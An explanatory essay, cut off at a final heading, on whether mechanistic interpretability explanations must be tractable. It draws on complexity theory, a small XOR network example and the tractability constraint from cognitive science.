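# Should mechanistic explanations of neural networks be required to be tractable?

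## Mechanistic explanation, computational hardness and three readings of the requirement

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network does what it does. The field's mechanistic explanations describe, step by step, how a network's internal parts produce a behaviour. Roughly speaking, computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time and memory needed to solve it stay manageable as the problem grows. The question of whether mechanistic explanations should be tractable has a precedent in cognitive science, where many researchers reject a theory of the mind if it requires the mind to perform a computation that no physical system could finish in realistic time.

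The requirement that a mechanistic explanation of a neural network be tractable can apply to the computation that the explanation attributes to the network, to finding the explanation, or to checking and using it. An explanation can meet one of these requirements and fail another, so an argument for one is not automatically an argument for the others.

### A network with six units

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers, each holding a number. The first layer holds the input. Every later unit multiplies the numbers in the layer before it by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) uses the classic design, the multi-layer perceptron. Its inner units replace any negative sum with zero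 (a function called ReLU), and its output unit gives 1 if its sum is zero or more, and 0 otherwise.

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. The number of layers is fixed, so the network takes the same number of successive steps whether the input is easy or hard. Large language models use a more elaborate design, the transformer, which contains multi-layer perceptrons. They write text by running one forward pass for each word or fragment of a word.

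Here is a network small enough to take in whole. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1, then three inner units and one output unit:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$$

The output unit computes $h_1 - 2h_2 + 5h_3 - 1$ and gives 1 if the result is at least zero. The network has only four possible inputs, so four forward passes give its output for every input.

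| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | sum | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The network outputs 1 exactly when its two inputs differ, a function that logicians call exclusive-or.

A circuit is a subset of the units, with the connections among them, that someone proposes as responsible for a behaviour. The unit $h_3$ is always zero, so removing it changes nothing, and the remaining five units form a circuit that is globally faithful, meaning that it matches the network on every possible input. Removing $h_2$ as well leaves four units that still give the right answer on the first three rows of the table but the wrong one on the last, where the sum becomes 1. This smaller circuit is locally faithful on those three inputs but not globally faithful. A researcher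 who tested only those three could not tell that the circuit fails on the last.

A circuit only picks out parts of a network, while an interpretation is a claim that the network, or some part of it, computes a certain function by a certain procedure. A reasonable interpretation of the six-unit network is that it computes exclusive-or by counting the ones ($h_1$), measuring how far the count exceeds one ($h_2$), and subtracting twice the excess from the count.

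Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, adopt the view from the philosophy of science that a mechanistic explanation describes entities, their activities and their organisation, and how these together produce the phenomenon. They criticise many interpretability studies for finding a neuron or circuit that causally affects the behaviour without specifying how it operates. In one of their examples, researchers had located the components of a GPT model that carry a piece of factual information. Contrary to what one would expect, altering those components was not a good way to edit the fact. Vilas and colleagues suspect that the researchers had misdescribed what the components do, because nobody had spelled out the whole sequence of steps from question to answer.

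### Which function, which procedure, which parts

The distinction between what a system computes and how it computes it comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. Marr proposed that a theory of a cognitive system should explain it at three levels. The computational level states which function from inputs to outputs the system computes. The algorithmic level states the procedure for computing it, and the implementation level states how physical parts carry out that procedure. *Cognition and Intractability*, a textbook by van Rooij, Blokpoel and colleagues on how computational limits constrain theories of the mind, illustrates the levels with Marr's example of a cash register. The function is addition. The procedure might work on decimal or binary digits, and the parts might be gears or transistors.

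The levels are partly independent, as comparing the little network with a second one shows. The second network has just two inner units, $\mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{relu}(x_2 - x_1)$. Its output unit adds them, subtracts 1 and again gives 1 if the result is at least zero. This network also computes exclusive-or, but by comparing the inputs in each direction rather than by counting. The two networks need the same computational-level theory but different algorithmic-level theories, and an observer could not tell them apart by their outputs alone.

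Vilas and colleagues carry the scheme over to language models, with factual recall as their worked case. At the computational level, the model receives a subject and a relation (France, capital) and returns the attribute that completes the fact (Paris), within some fixed domain of facts. Their candidate procedure, which they base on earlier experimental work, raises the scores of all attributes associated with France, does the same for attributes associated with being a capital and for those associated with the pair, combines the scores and returns the attribute with the highest total. For the implementation they point to the perceptron layers inside the transformer, which can act as a memory of paired keys and values: a key responds to a pattern in the input, and its value supplies the associated information. (They also put a level of "primitive" operations between the procedure and the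 parts, and the key-value memory is their example of one.)

The discussion of tractability below mostly concerns the upper two levels. The distinction between them matters because a function can be hard to compute by one procedure and easy by another, or hard by every procedure.

### When a problem is hard

Van Rooij and colleagues introduce hardness with the example of a customer in a pizzeria. If there are 30 toppings and any combination is allowed, the customer has more than a billion pizzas to choose from. A brain that considered 100 pizzas per second would need about four months to get through them all and pick the best.

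A computer is much faster than a brain but runs into the same problem. One that checks a billion combinations per second needs about one second for 30 items. For 60 items there are $2^{60}$ subsets, about $1.15 \times 10^{18}$, and the computer needs about 37 years. For 100 items it needs about 40 trillion years. Faster hardware helps little because every extra item doubles the work, so a machine a thousand times as fast handles only ten more items in the same time. By contrast, a procedure whose number of steps grows with the square of the number of items takes 10,000 steps for 100 items, which the same computer finishes in a hundred-thousandth of a second.

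Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some polynomial-time algorithm solves it. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than $n^c$, where $n$ is the size of the input and $c$ is a constant. The class of tractable problems is called P. (Strictly, P contains only yes-or-no questions, but one can usually recast other problems in that form.) This definition of tractability is a little crude, since an algorithm that takes $n^{50}$ steps is useless in practice.

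The definition applies to the problem, not to any one algorithm, so the 40 trillion years show only that trying all subsets is a bad procedure. If the customer's enjoyment of a pizza is the sum of his enjoyment of each topping, the problem is easy, because he can go down the menu once and take everything he likes. Van Rooij and colleagues note that this would make for an overcrowded pizza, because toppings interact. Someone may like pineapple with ham but dislike it with olives. Once the theory allows for interactions between pairs of toppings, the problem becomes NP-hard, and there is probably no quick procedure for solving it.

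The class NP consists of the yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), gives the example of a boss who asks an employee for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, a group known as a clique. Anyone given 300 names can quickly check them pair by pair. But Fortnow writes that nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. Every problem in P is also in NP, but whether every problem in NP is also in P is a famous open question.

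A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. "At least as hard" is defined by reductions, which are fast translations of one problem into another. Suppose someone wants to find 300 users, no two of whom are friends. They can draw up a new network that links two users exactly when they are not friends, and look for a clique of 300 in it. This translation is fast, so a fast method for finding cliques would give a fast method for finding groups of strangers. If groups of strangers are hard to find, cliques must therefore be hard to find too. To prove that a new problem is hard, researchers translate a known hard problem into it, which is how Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding small circuits in a neural network is hard. By Fortnow's count, tens of thousands of problems are linked to one another in this way, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for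 all.

If a problem is NP-hard, no polynomial-time algorithm solves it correctly on every input, unless P equals NP. This doesn't imply that typical inputs, or any particular input, are hard. Fortnow remarks that P could differ from NP while existing programs and neural nets work well on the problems people care about.

Fixed-parameter tractability is a finer measure that shows where a problem's difficulty comes from. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time $f(k) \cdot n^c$, where $n$ is the input size, $k$ is a chosen parameter of the problem, $f$ is any computable function, however fast it grows, and $c$ is a constant that does not depend on $k$. The class of such problems is called FPT. As long as $k$ is small, the running time stays manageable even for large inputs.

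Two questions about a group of 1,000 people show how much difference this makes. The first asks for ten people such that every friendship in the group involves at least one of them (a "vertex cover" of size ten). One of the two friends in any friendship must be among the ten, so a computer can pick a friendship, try each friend in turn, remove the friendships that person covers, and repeat. Each line of attempts ends after ten picks, so there are at most about 2,000 points of choice, with at most half a million friendships to look through at each. At a billion steps per second, this takes about a second. The second question asks for ten people who are all friends with each other (a "clique" of size ten). There are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ groups of ten, and trying them all would take the same computer about eight million years. Faster methods exist, but in all the known ones the exponent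 of $n$ grows with the size of the clique.

The second problem is the standard example of W[1]-hardness. A problem with a parameter is W[1]-hard if it is at least as hard as finding a clique of size $k$, under translations that keep the parameter from growing with the input. W[1]-hardness is good evidence that a problem has no FPT algorithm, just as NP-hardness is good evidence that it has no polynomial-time algorithm. It therefore suggests that a hard problem will not become easy just because the parameter is small.

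### What the hardness results assume

All of this is conditional. Adolfi and colleagues say explicitly that their own theorems depend on two unproved conjectures, P ≠ NP and FPT ≠ W[1]. The second is the stronger claim. If P = NP, cliques of any size $k$ could be found in polynomial time, and W[1] would equal FPT. But if W[1] = FPT and P ≠ NP, NP-hard problems would still have no polynomial-time algorithms.

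The conjectures remain open, although AI systems settled many famous mathematical problems in 2026. Fortnow described P versus NP as open on 3 December 2026 and said that he expects no proof in his lifetime. Others are more hopeful, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Basu and Sabin (2026) quote in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* as feeling "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off. Both men, like most of their colleagues, believe that P ≠ NP. The nearest thing to progress is a computer-checked proof from Anthropic that VP ≠ VNP, which Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). This is the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, for computations that build up polynomials using only addition and multiplication.

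The other conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1], has lost some of its support. One reason for believing it was that it follows from a stronger claim, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis says that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps, for some constant $c$ greater than zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of which mentions three variables. OpenAI proved the hypothesis false in late October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) then gave a second proof.

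Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the hypothesis's many consequences do not become false because one argument for them has failed. Researchers still treat FPT ≠ W[1] as a safe assumption. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) derives new results from it. Siam (2026), in *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT*, mentions the new 3-SAT algorithm but still offers a proof of W[1]-hardness as evidence that a problem has no fixed-parameter algorithm. However, there is now one fewer reason to believe FPT ≠ W[1] than there was in September.

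The refutation makes no practical difference. Using OpenAI's own choice of parameters, Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of the new algorithm with the best bound just does an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every input that any computer could store.

AI-assisted work that autumn also refuted the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses, but these concern how much problems already in P can be sped up, and proofs of NP-hardness or W[1]-hardness do not rely on them. By contrast, the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released in the same weeks, implies that many optimisation problems are NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than a standard method does, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*.

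### Three requirements

The phrase "solvable in polynomial time" doesn't specify what solves the problem or which object's size the running time is measured against. The three requirements specify these differently.

The requirement on the attributed computation is that the network must be able to carry out the computation attributed to it. Tractability is measured relative to the size of the network's input, and the computation must fit within one forward pass or, for a language model, within the passes it makes before it answers. Cognitive scientists apply a directly analogous test to theories of the mind. Vilas and colleagues endorse something close to this requirement when they warn that researchers can accidentally describe a model as solving computational problems that no real system could solve, or that are beyond what a transformer can express.

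Under the requirement on the search, an explanation must be of a kind that people can find with feasible effort. Researchers and their computers do the searching, and the effort is measured against the size of the network. The six-unit network has $2^6 = 64$ subsets of units, which a person can go through by hand in an afternoon. A network of 60 units is still tiny, but going through its subsets would require the 37-year search described above. Whether larger networks can meet the requirement therefore depends on whether there is a better method than going through every subset.

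The third reading applies the requirement to use, so it must be feasible to check the explanation against the network or to get answers out of it. Here the reader does the work, perhaps with software, and feasibility depends on the combined size of the explanation and the question. Adolfi and colleagues mention an account on which being "efficiently queriable" is part of what makes something an explanation.

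It is easy to find cases that satisfy one requirement and violate another. Suppose an observer watches a network plan delivery routes, sees that it returns the shortest route in every example with five or six stops, and concludes that it computes the shortest route through any list of stops whatever. Finding this interpretation took no effort. But the problem is NP-hard, and the interpretation credits a fixed stack of layers with solving it for lists of every length. It fails the requirement on the attributed computation and passes the one on the search. (On use it does middling well. The observer can check it on short lists, but to predict the network's output for a thousand stops he would have to solve the thousand-stop problem himself.)

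The factors of a number can be much harder to find than to check. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but confirming that 83 and 97 do takes one multiplication. For a 600-digit number, finding the factors is infeasible with any publicly known method on an ordinary computer, while checking them is still easy. A network could take two whole numbers greater than 1, multiply them, and output 1 only if the product equals a particular 600-digit number stored in its weights. An explanation that names the inputs that make it output 1 would be very short, and anyone could check it with a single forward pass, but finding it would require factoring the number.

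The example depends on factorisation staying hard, as does RSA encryption, and nobody has proved that factorisation is even NP-hard. Tangermann (2026), in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, reported in early December that no AI company had publicly announced a way to break RSA, although the US National Security Agency said that AI labs had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. If factorisation turns out to be easy, the example can instead use the problem of finding a large clique hidden in a graph.

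The same gap exists in mathematics. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, Dean and Naibo (2024) note that finding a proof typically involves an unbounded search, while verifying one does not. They use results from computability and complexity theory to argue that settling open questions will remain inherently difficult for any computational system. Two years later, as Basu and Sabin report, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the help of the company's model Claude. This is consistent with Dean and Naibo's argument, since a problem can be hard in general and still be solved in a particular case. Similarly, a theorem about how hard explanations are to find in general leaves open whether somebody will find the explanation of a given network.

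The full trace of a network, by contrast, is easy to get and check but can be useless to a reader. A trace is a record of every number that every unit takes during a forward pass, and the table above is the complete set of traces for the six-unit network. To get one, a researcher runs the network and saves the intermediate results. Its numbers all come from operations the network performs, and anyone can check them by running the network again. So it satisfies the first two requirements and half of the third. For a model with billions of weights, however, the trace of a single pass records the outcome of billions of multiplications, and a reader who wants to know why the model refused a request, or whether it would have complied if the user had worded it differently, will learn nothing from reading it. Collecting the traces for all inputs would not solve this, because the number of rows doubles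 with each binary input, from four rows for two inputs to $2^{60}$ for sixty.

Even when an object is short enough to read, people can check it without understanding it. The day after OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, Aaronson wrote that the proof-checking program Lean had certified the proof, but that apparently no human had yet understood it. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without help from an AI.

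## The tractability constraint in cognitive science

The requirement on the attributed computation has its model in cognitive science, in a rule against intractable theories of the mind that researchers call the tractability constraint. The argument for this rule runs as follows:

1. People exercise a capacity such as seeing or planning by computing a function from inputs to outputs, and they compute it with a physical system that has limited time and memory.
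2. They do this on inputs of realistic size, within seconds or minutes.
3. No physical system can compute an NP-hard function exactly, on every input of realistic size, within seconds or minutes.
4. So the function that people compute when they exercise the capacity is not NP-hard.

Isaac, Szymanik and Verbrugge (2014), in *Logic and Complexity in Cognitive Science*, support the first premise, that thinking is computation, partly on the grounds that it is useful. It lets researchers form precise hypotheses about which tasks a mind can and cannot perform. It also fits how experimental psychologists already study people, which is by giving them tasks with an input, such as a picture, and a required output, such as a judgement or an action. The rest of the argument depends on this premise, so it does not apply if minds do not compute.

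Critics of the second premise object that everyday inputs are small. A student in a logic exam may have to check a formula of 18 symbols, and complexity theory describes how difficulty grows with input size, so it doesn't measure how hard that one formula is. Szymanik and Verbrugge (2018), in *Tractability and the computational mind*, reply that although each input is small, there is no fixed limit on how large the next one may be. They regard unlimited input size as an idealisation, like the point masses of Newtonian physics, and think any ceiling would be arbitrary. Generative grammar grew out of the same idealisation, which in linguistics means allowing sentences of any length. This is a fair defence of using complexity theory, but it leaves open how large an input has to be before the hardness matters. Besold and Robere (2013), in *A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence*,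 read a hardness result as an upper bound, different for each problem, on the size of input that a finite system can solve comfortably.

To support the third premise, van Rooij (2015) points out in *How the curse of intractability can be cognitive science’s blessing* that a procedure that needs $2^n$ steps takes 35 millennia on an input of size 50 at 1,000 steps per second. Seeing, categorising and learning a language all involve inputs of intermediate to large size.

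The words "exactly" and "every" in the third premise matter because someone who uses a shortcut that gives the right output for only most inputs is computing a different function. *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and Wareham, 2012) therefore rejects heuristics as explanations of how people compute intractable functions.

### From visual search to a general rule

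Researchers first encountered the problem while studying particular cognitive capacities. In 1988 Hector Levesque pointed out that general logical reasoning includes NP-complete problems, which are NP-hard problems that also belong to NP. One is satisfiability, the general version of 3-SAT, in which the conditions can be any logical formula. A mind that applied standard logic to arbitrary statements would have to solve this problem.

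Szymanik and Verbrugge report that some researchers responded by looking for fragments of language in which reasoning is easier. A computer can decide in polynomial time whether a set of sentences like "All A's are B" and "Some A's are not B" can all be true together. If the sentences may also contain relative clauses, as in "Every A who is not C is B", the problem becomes NP-complete.

At about the same time, the vision researcher John Tsotsos analysed the task of finding something in an image in *The Complexity of Perceptual Search Tasks*. He distinguished a purely bottom-up search, which uses only the image, from a search directed by the task. He proved that the bottom-up version is NP-complete in the size of the image, and that the directed version takes time proportional to the number of items on display. The bottom-up version is hard only because it requires working out which pixels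 belong to objects, and even an image of ten by ten pixels has $2^{100}$ subsets of pixels. Tsotsos concluded that vision researchers should give up purely bottom-up schemes meant to cover vision in full generality.

People and animals nevertheless search scenes very well. Tsotsos's *Analyzing vision at the complexity level* (1990) resolves this apparent contradiction by supposing that the visual system solves a reshaped problem, made tractable by approximations and better use of its resources. *The Search Image Hypothesis in Animal behavior* offers some support from zoology, because directed search corresponds to a broad range of natural problems in which an animal looks for a particular target and attention alters how it searches.

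Paul Kube replied in 1991 that unrestricted visual search cannot be both biologically plausible and NP-complete. A critic can raise this kind of objection to any hardness result in cognitive science without disputing the mathematics. A proof of NP-hardness applies to a formal problem, and the hard inputs to that problem may never reach an eye.

In 1965, the computer scientists Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds proposed identifying tractable problems with the class P. Szymanik and Verbrugge credit Marcello Frixione with extending this into a general rule about minds, which he published in 2001. In 2008, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues asked that the computations in a model of cognition be tractable in the real world as well as in the small world of an experiment. They wrote, "This eliminates NP-hard models that lead to computational explosion" (quoted in van Rooij, 2018, *Why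 cognitive scientists should care about computational complexity*).

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij has done the most to develop the constraint, starting with her 2003 doctoral thesis. She set out her position in a 2008 article, "The Tractable Cognition Thesis", and later wrote the textbook *Cognition and Intractability* (2019) with Blokpoel and colleagues. The book includes a chapter titled "Replies to Common Objections".

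### P-Cognition and FPT-Cognition

*Tractable Cognition* (van Rooij, 2003) separates the general thesis that cognitive systems compute only tractable functions from two ways of making it precise. The P-Cognition thesis, which van Rooij described as the dominant view in the field, holds that these functions are all computable in polynomial time. Her own proposal, the FPT-Cognition thesis, holds that they are fixed-parameter tractable for some input parameters that are small in practice. Every function in P is also fixed-parameter tractable, so FPT-Cognition excludes fewer theories.

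Van Rooij prefers FPT-Cognition because P-Cognition excludes too much. A problem can be NP-hard because of inputs that people rarely or never meet, and be manageable on the rest. Szymanik and Verbrugge illustrate this with the problem of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The problem is NP-hard in general, but if all the cities lie on a circle, the traveller just goes round it. If a few cities lie inside the circle, the problem is still fairly easy, because the part of the running time that grows faster than any polynomial depends only on the number of cities inside. A theorist has to reject the claim that people find shortest round trips under P-Cognition, but may keep it for maps with few inner cities under FPT-Cognition.

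Language may provide a similar case. Suppose someone says that Judit went to Susan's house to play chess, and adds, "She beat her although she played black." The listener has to work out who each "she" and "her" is. Eric Ristad argued in 1993 that the general problem is NP-complete, and that any good theory of how pronouns get their reference must be at least that complex. Ordinary conversations have few candidates for each pronoun, so some parameter may well keep the problem manageable. But as far as Szymanik and Verbrugge knew in 2018, nobody had done the analysis that would show which one.

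Besold and Robere add a psychological consideration in favour of FPT-Cognition, based on the theorem that a problem is fixed-parameter tractable exactly when a polynomial-time procedure can shrink any instance to an equivalent one whose size depends only on the parameter. The earlier question of whether ten people out of 1,000 can cover every friendship in the group is an example. Anyone with more than ten friends must be among the ten, because leaving them out would mean including all of their friends, who number more than ten. Once these people are included, nobody else has more than ten uncovered friendships, so the remaining picks can cover at most 100. If more than 100 friendships are left, the answer is no. Otherwise, the remaining problem is small, however large the group was.

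According to Besold and Robere, experiments on problem solving often find that people do something similar, replacing a complex problem with a simpler one that has the same solution. The parallel is suggestive, but the theorem guarantees only that a shrinking procedure exists and gives no reason to think that people use it.

The FPT version has a loophole, because any computable function is fixed-parameter tractable if the parameter is the size of the whole input. The definition doesn't limit how fast running time can grow with the parameter. A theorist who invokes FPT-Cognition therefore needs evidence that the parameter is small for the people and situations in question.

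### A theory of analogy that fails the test

Dedre Gentner's 1983 structure-mapping theory is a good example because it is influential and clearly fails the P-Cognition test. It explains how people see analogies, such as the one between an atom and the solar system. A person represents the solar system as a structure of objects (sun, planet) and predicates that relate them (the sun attracts the planet, the sun has more mass). Some predicates take other predicates as arguments. For example, "cause" links the attraction and the difference in mass, taken together, to the planet's revolving around the sun. The person represents the atom with the same kind of structure, with a nucleus and an electron as the objects.

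Drawing the analogy means mapping one structure onto the other. Each item may correspond to at most one item in the other structure, and if two predicates correspond, their arguments must correspond too. Of the mappings that meet these conditions, the person picks the best, which is roughly the one that preserves the most higher-order predicates, such as "cause". In Marr's terms, this is a computational-level theory, with two structures as input and the best mapping as output.

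If both structures have $n$ items, the number of possible mappings, before any check for consistency, is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} \binom{n}{k}^2 k!$$

where $k$ is the number of items that get a partner. Van Rooij, Evans and colleagues, in *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models*, put this at 13,327 for six items. For 18 items it exceeds the number of seconds since the Big Bang. The problem is NP-hard, so if P ≠ NP, no cleverer procedure is fast on all inputs either.

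Gentner and two colleagues had written a program that computes such mappings, and had noticed that it took longer to match a composer with a general than to match the atom with the solar system. Size did not explain the difference, because the larger structure has 11 items in both cases. They suspected that two other features of the inputs made the problem hard, repetition and flatness. Predicates in the atom example are nested up to four deep, while the composer example has no nesting.

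Van Rooij and colleagues tested these guesses mathematically. They measured flatness as the number of items divided by the depth of nesting, and proved that the problem stays fixed-parameter intractable even when this ratio is small. It also stays intractable when the depth, the number of arguments per predicate and the number of times a predicate label recurs are all small together. (The result about arguments undercuts another hopeful idea, that the limits of working memory make analogy tractable by keeping the number of arguments low.)

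Limiting the number of objects in both structures does make it possible to find the best mapping in reasonable time, however many predicates there are. The formula above gives a rough idea of why. Including partial pairings, there are seven ways to pair the two objects in the atom with the two in the solar system, and 13,327 ways to pair the composer's six objects with the general's six. Once the objects are paired, the requirement that arguments correspond leaves much less freedom in matching the predicates.

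The theory can therefore be kept in a revised form: people draw analogies as Gentner described when the structures contain few objects. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that this revision is plausible only if there is evidence that the structures people actually compare are restricted in this way. In her 2018 talk, van Rooij also proposes testing in the laboratory whether performance breaks down when the parameter is large, which the revised theory predicts and the original did not.

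Van Rooij's 2015 paper distinguishes two ways a theory's domain can fail to match that of the capacity it explains. Let a theory $T$ assign an output to every input in a domain $I_T$, and let the capacity $\varphi$ operate on a domain $I_\varphi$. If $T$ gives the right output on all of $I_\varphi$ but $I_T$ also includes inputs outside $I_\varphi$, $T$ is an overgeneralisation. If $T$ is correct on only part of $I_\varphi$ and omits the rest, it is an undergeneralisation, as models of toy problems often are. A function that is tractable on some domain is tractable on every smaller domain within it, because the same procedure still works. Restricting an intractable theory to a smaller domain can therefore yield a tractable theory that is still fairly general. A proof that $T$ is intractable may mean only that the theorist chose too wide a domain.

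### What experiments have found

The behavioural evidence is mixed. Szymanik and Verbrugge review cases that fit P-Cognition, cases that fit only FPT-Cognition and some that fit neither very well.

The muddy children puzzle fits P-Cognition only if its usual representation is changed. Several children have played outside, and some have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father announces that at least one is muddy and repeatedly asks whether anyone knows that they are muddy. Logicians usually model the puzzle by listing every combination of muddy and clean, which makes $2^n$ possible worlds for $n$ children, or more than a million for 20. People seem unlikely to build such a model. Nina Gierasimczuk and Szymanik found a model based on what each child can see, with an initial size of only $2n + 1$, or 41 for 20 children. The puzzle is tractable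 in this model, so the intractability came from the logicians' choice of model.

Reasoning about false beliefs is a candidate for FPT-Cognition. In a typical experiment, a child hears a story in which a chocolate bar is moved, then says where someone who missed the move thinks it is. Iris van de Pol and colleagues formalised the general task, in which a series of events changes what the characters know, and proved that it is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. It contains NP, so a PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as an NP-complete one. The task is fixed-parameter tractable if the number of updates and the number of events per update are both small, which is true in standard experiments but may not be in real life.

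However, the same analysis doesn't explain the best-known finding about these tasks. At around age four, children can usually answer a question about what Murat believes, but they can't usually answer one about what Ayla believes about Murat's belief until they are between five and seven. This nesting makes little difference to the complexity in the formal analysis. Szymanik and Verbrugge suggest that working memory is the limiting factor, since the child must remember an intermediate answer while working out the next.

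In a short game where two players take turns to stop or continue, a player can find the best move by working backwards from the last decision. This takes polynomial time in the size of the game tree, so by the standards of complexity theory the task is easier than the general false-belief task. Yet children learn to apply second-order reasoning in such games a few years later than in stories, and even adults often do badly without training. Eye-tracking and reaction times indicate that most players instead reason forwards from the first move and backtrack when they foresee trouble.

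Two lines of work on language and concepts look more favourable to the constraint. In experiments by Fabian Schlotterbeck and Oliver Bott, whether a quantifier construction was tractable helped to predict how hard people found it to process. In Jacob Feldman's study of 76 artificial concepts, the length of the shortest logical formula for a concept accounted for half the variation in how hard it was to learn. But when Steven Piantadosi and colleagues later compared languages in which people might represent concepts, intractable ones fitted people's responses better than a tractable one. They did not test other tractable languages.

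Most of these studies compare the difficulty of tasks at small sizes, which the constraint doesn't predict. The constraint allows tractable tasks to feel hard, and it allows people to solve small instances of an intractable task, such as one with three characters and one chocolate bar. So the findings on games don't refute the constraint, and Feldman's correlation doesn't confirm it. Van Rooij proposed a test that does bear on the constraint, in which the experimenter raises the critical parameter until performance should collapse.

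### Parallel brains, exotic hardware and unproved conjectures

Running times counted in single steps still matter for the brain, even though it does many things at once. Parallel processing helps little, for the same reason that a faster machine helps little. If each of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons could check 1,000 candidate solutions a second on its own, which is far more than a neuron could plausibly do, a search over 100 items with $2^{100}$ candidates would still take more than 400 million years. In general, a number of processors that grows only polynomially with the input cannot reduce a super-polynomial running time to a polynomial one.

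In the talk, van Rooij also appeals to the invariance thesis, according to which all reasonable kinds of computer, including neural networks, can simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown. If that is right, a problem that is intractable for a desktop computer is also intractable for a brain.

Quantum computers may be an exception to the invariance thesis, because they can factor whole numbers in polynomial time. But factoring is not known to be NP-hard, and most experts doubt that quantum computers can solve NP-hard problems efficiently. Aaronson warns in the header of his blog that they won't solve hard problems instantly "by just trying all solutions in parallel" (*I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). The best general method of quantum search needs a number of steps close to the square root of the number of candidates. For 100 items that is still about $2^{50}$ steps,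 which would take about 35,000 years at van Rooij's rate of 1,000 per second. So showing that the brain is a quantum computer, which nobody has done, would not make the typical NP-hard theory tractable.

The case for analogue brains starts from Hava Siegelmann's work on neural networks that compute with infinitely precise real numbers. In theory, such networks can compute things that no digital computer can. Isaac and colleagues object that every physical system, including the brain, is subject to thermal noise, which destroys that precision. Siegelmann had already answered that any given computation needs only finitely many digits. But the number of digits needed grows with the length of the computation, so a network that could run for any length of time would still need unlimited precision. This debate is about what can be computed given any amount of time, but the point about noise also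 applies to an analogue device meant to speed up an exponential search by packing the candidates into the digits of one number.

The objection that P ≠ NP is unproved is stronger than the appeals to hardware. Van Rooij wrote in 2015 that cognitive scientists did not contest the conjecture. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and raised it to 96% after the proof that VP ≠ VNP. These changes are small, but the refutation affects how one should state the third premise. Van Rooij said in a 2018 talk that NP-hard functions require "exponential time (or worse)". That no longer follows, since 3-SAT is NP-hard and can be solved in less than exponential time. The wording in her 2015 paper, "super-polynomial time", is still correct if P ≠ NP.

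A super-polynomial running time eventually outgrows every polynomial, but it can still be modest at realistic input sizes. For example, Aaronson reports that Anthropic's version of the proof of VP ≠ VNP shows that certain algebraic computations need at least $\exp(\Omega(\log^{4/3} n))$ operations, which is a super-polynomial bound. If the unspecified constant is 1, this bound is about half a million for $n = 1{,}000$, which is less than $n^2$. So P ≠ NP alone does not establish that an NP-hard function is infeasible to compute for inputs of the size that people deal with.

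The rest of the support for the third premise is empirical. For many NP-hard problems, decades of effort have produced no exact method that is fast on every input of moderate size, and Szeider's calculation shows that the new 3-SAT algorithm does not change this. A proof that P = NP would not necessarily change it either, because, as Basu and Sabin note, the resulting method might be too slow to use. Someone who maintains that the brain has a fast exact method is claiming that evolution produced an algorithm that computer scientists have not found, which is possible but would need some evidence.

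Finally, polynomial time can be far too slow. In van Rooij's comparison, a procedure with $n^2$ steps takes 1.67 minutes on an input of size 1,000, and at the same speed a procedure with $n^3$ steps takes more than a day. People recognise a friend much faster than either. Besold and Robere accept that "polynomial" is only a stand-in, and interpret P-Cognition as the claim that people can comfortably solve non-trivial instances of a problem, up to a size that depends on the problem. They make a similar allowance for FPT, and observe that for most problems known to be fixed-parameter tractable, the explosive part of the running time is reasonable when the parameter is small. The objection is correct, but it shows that the constraint is too lenient, since a theory can satisfy it and still require far too much time. It does not defend theories that fail the constraint.

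### A rule for excluding theories

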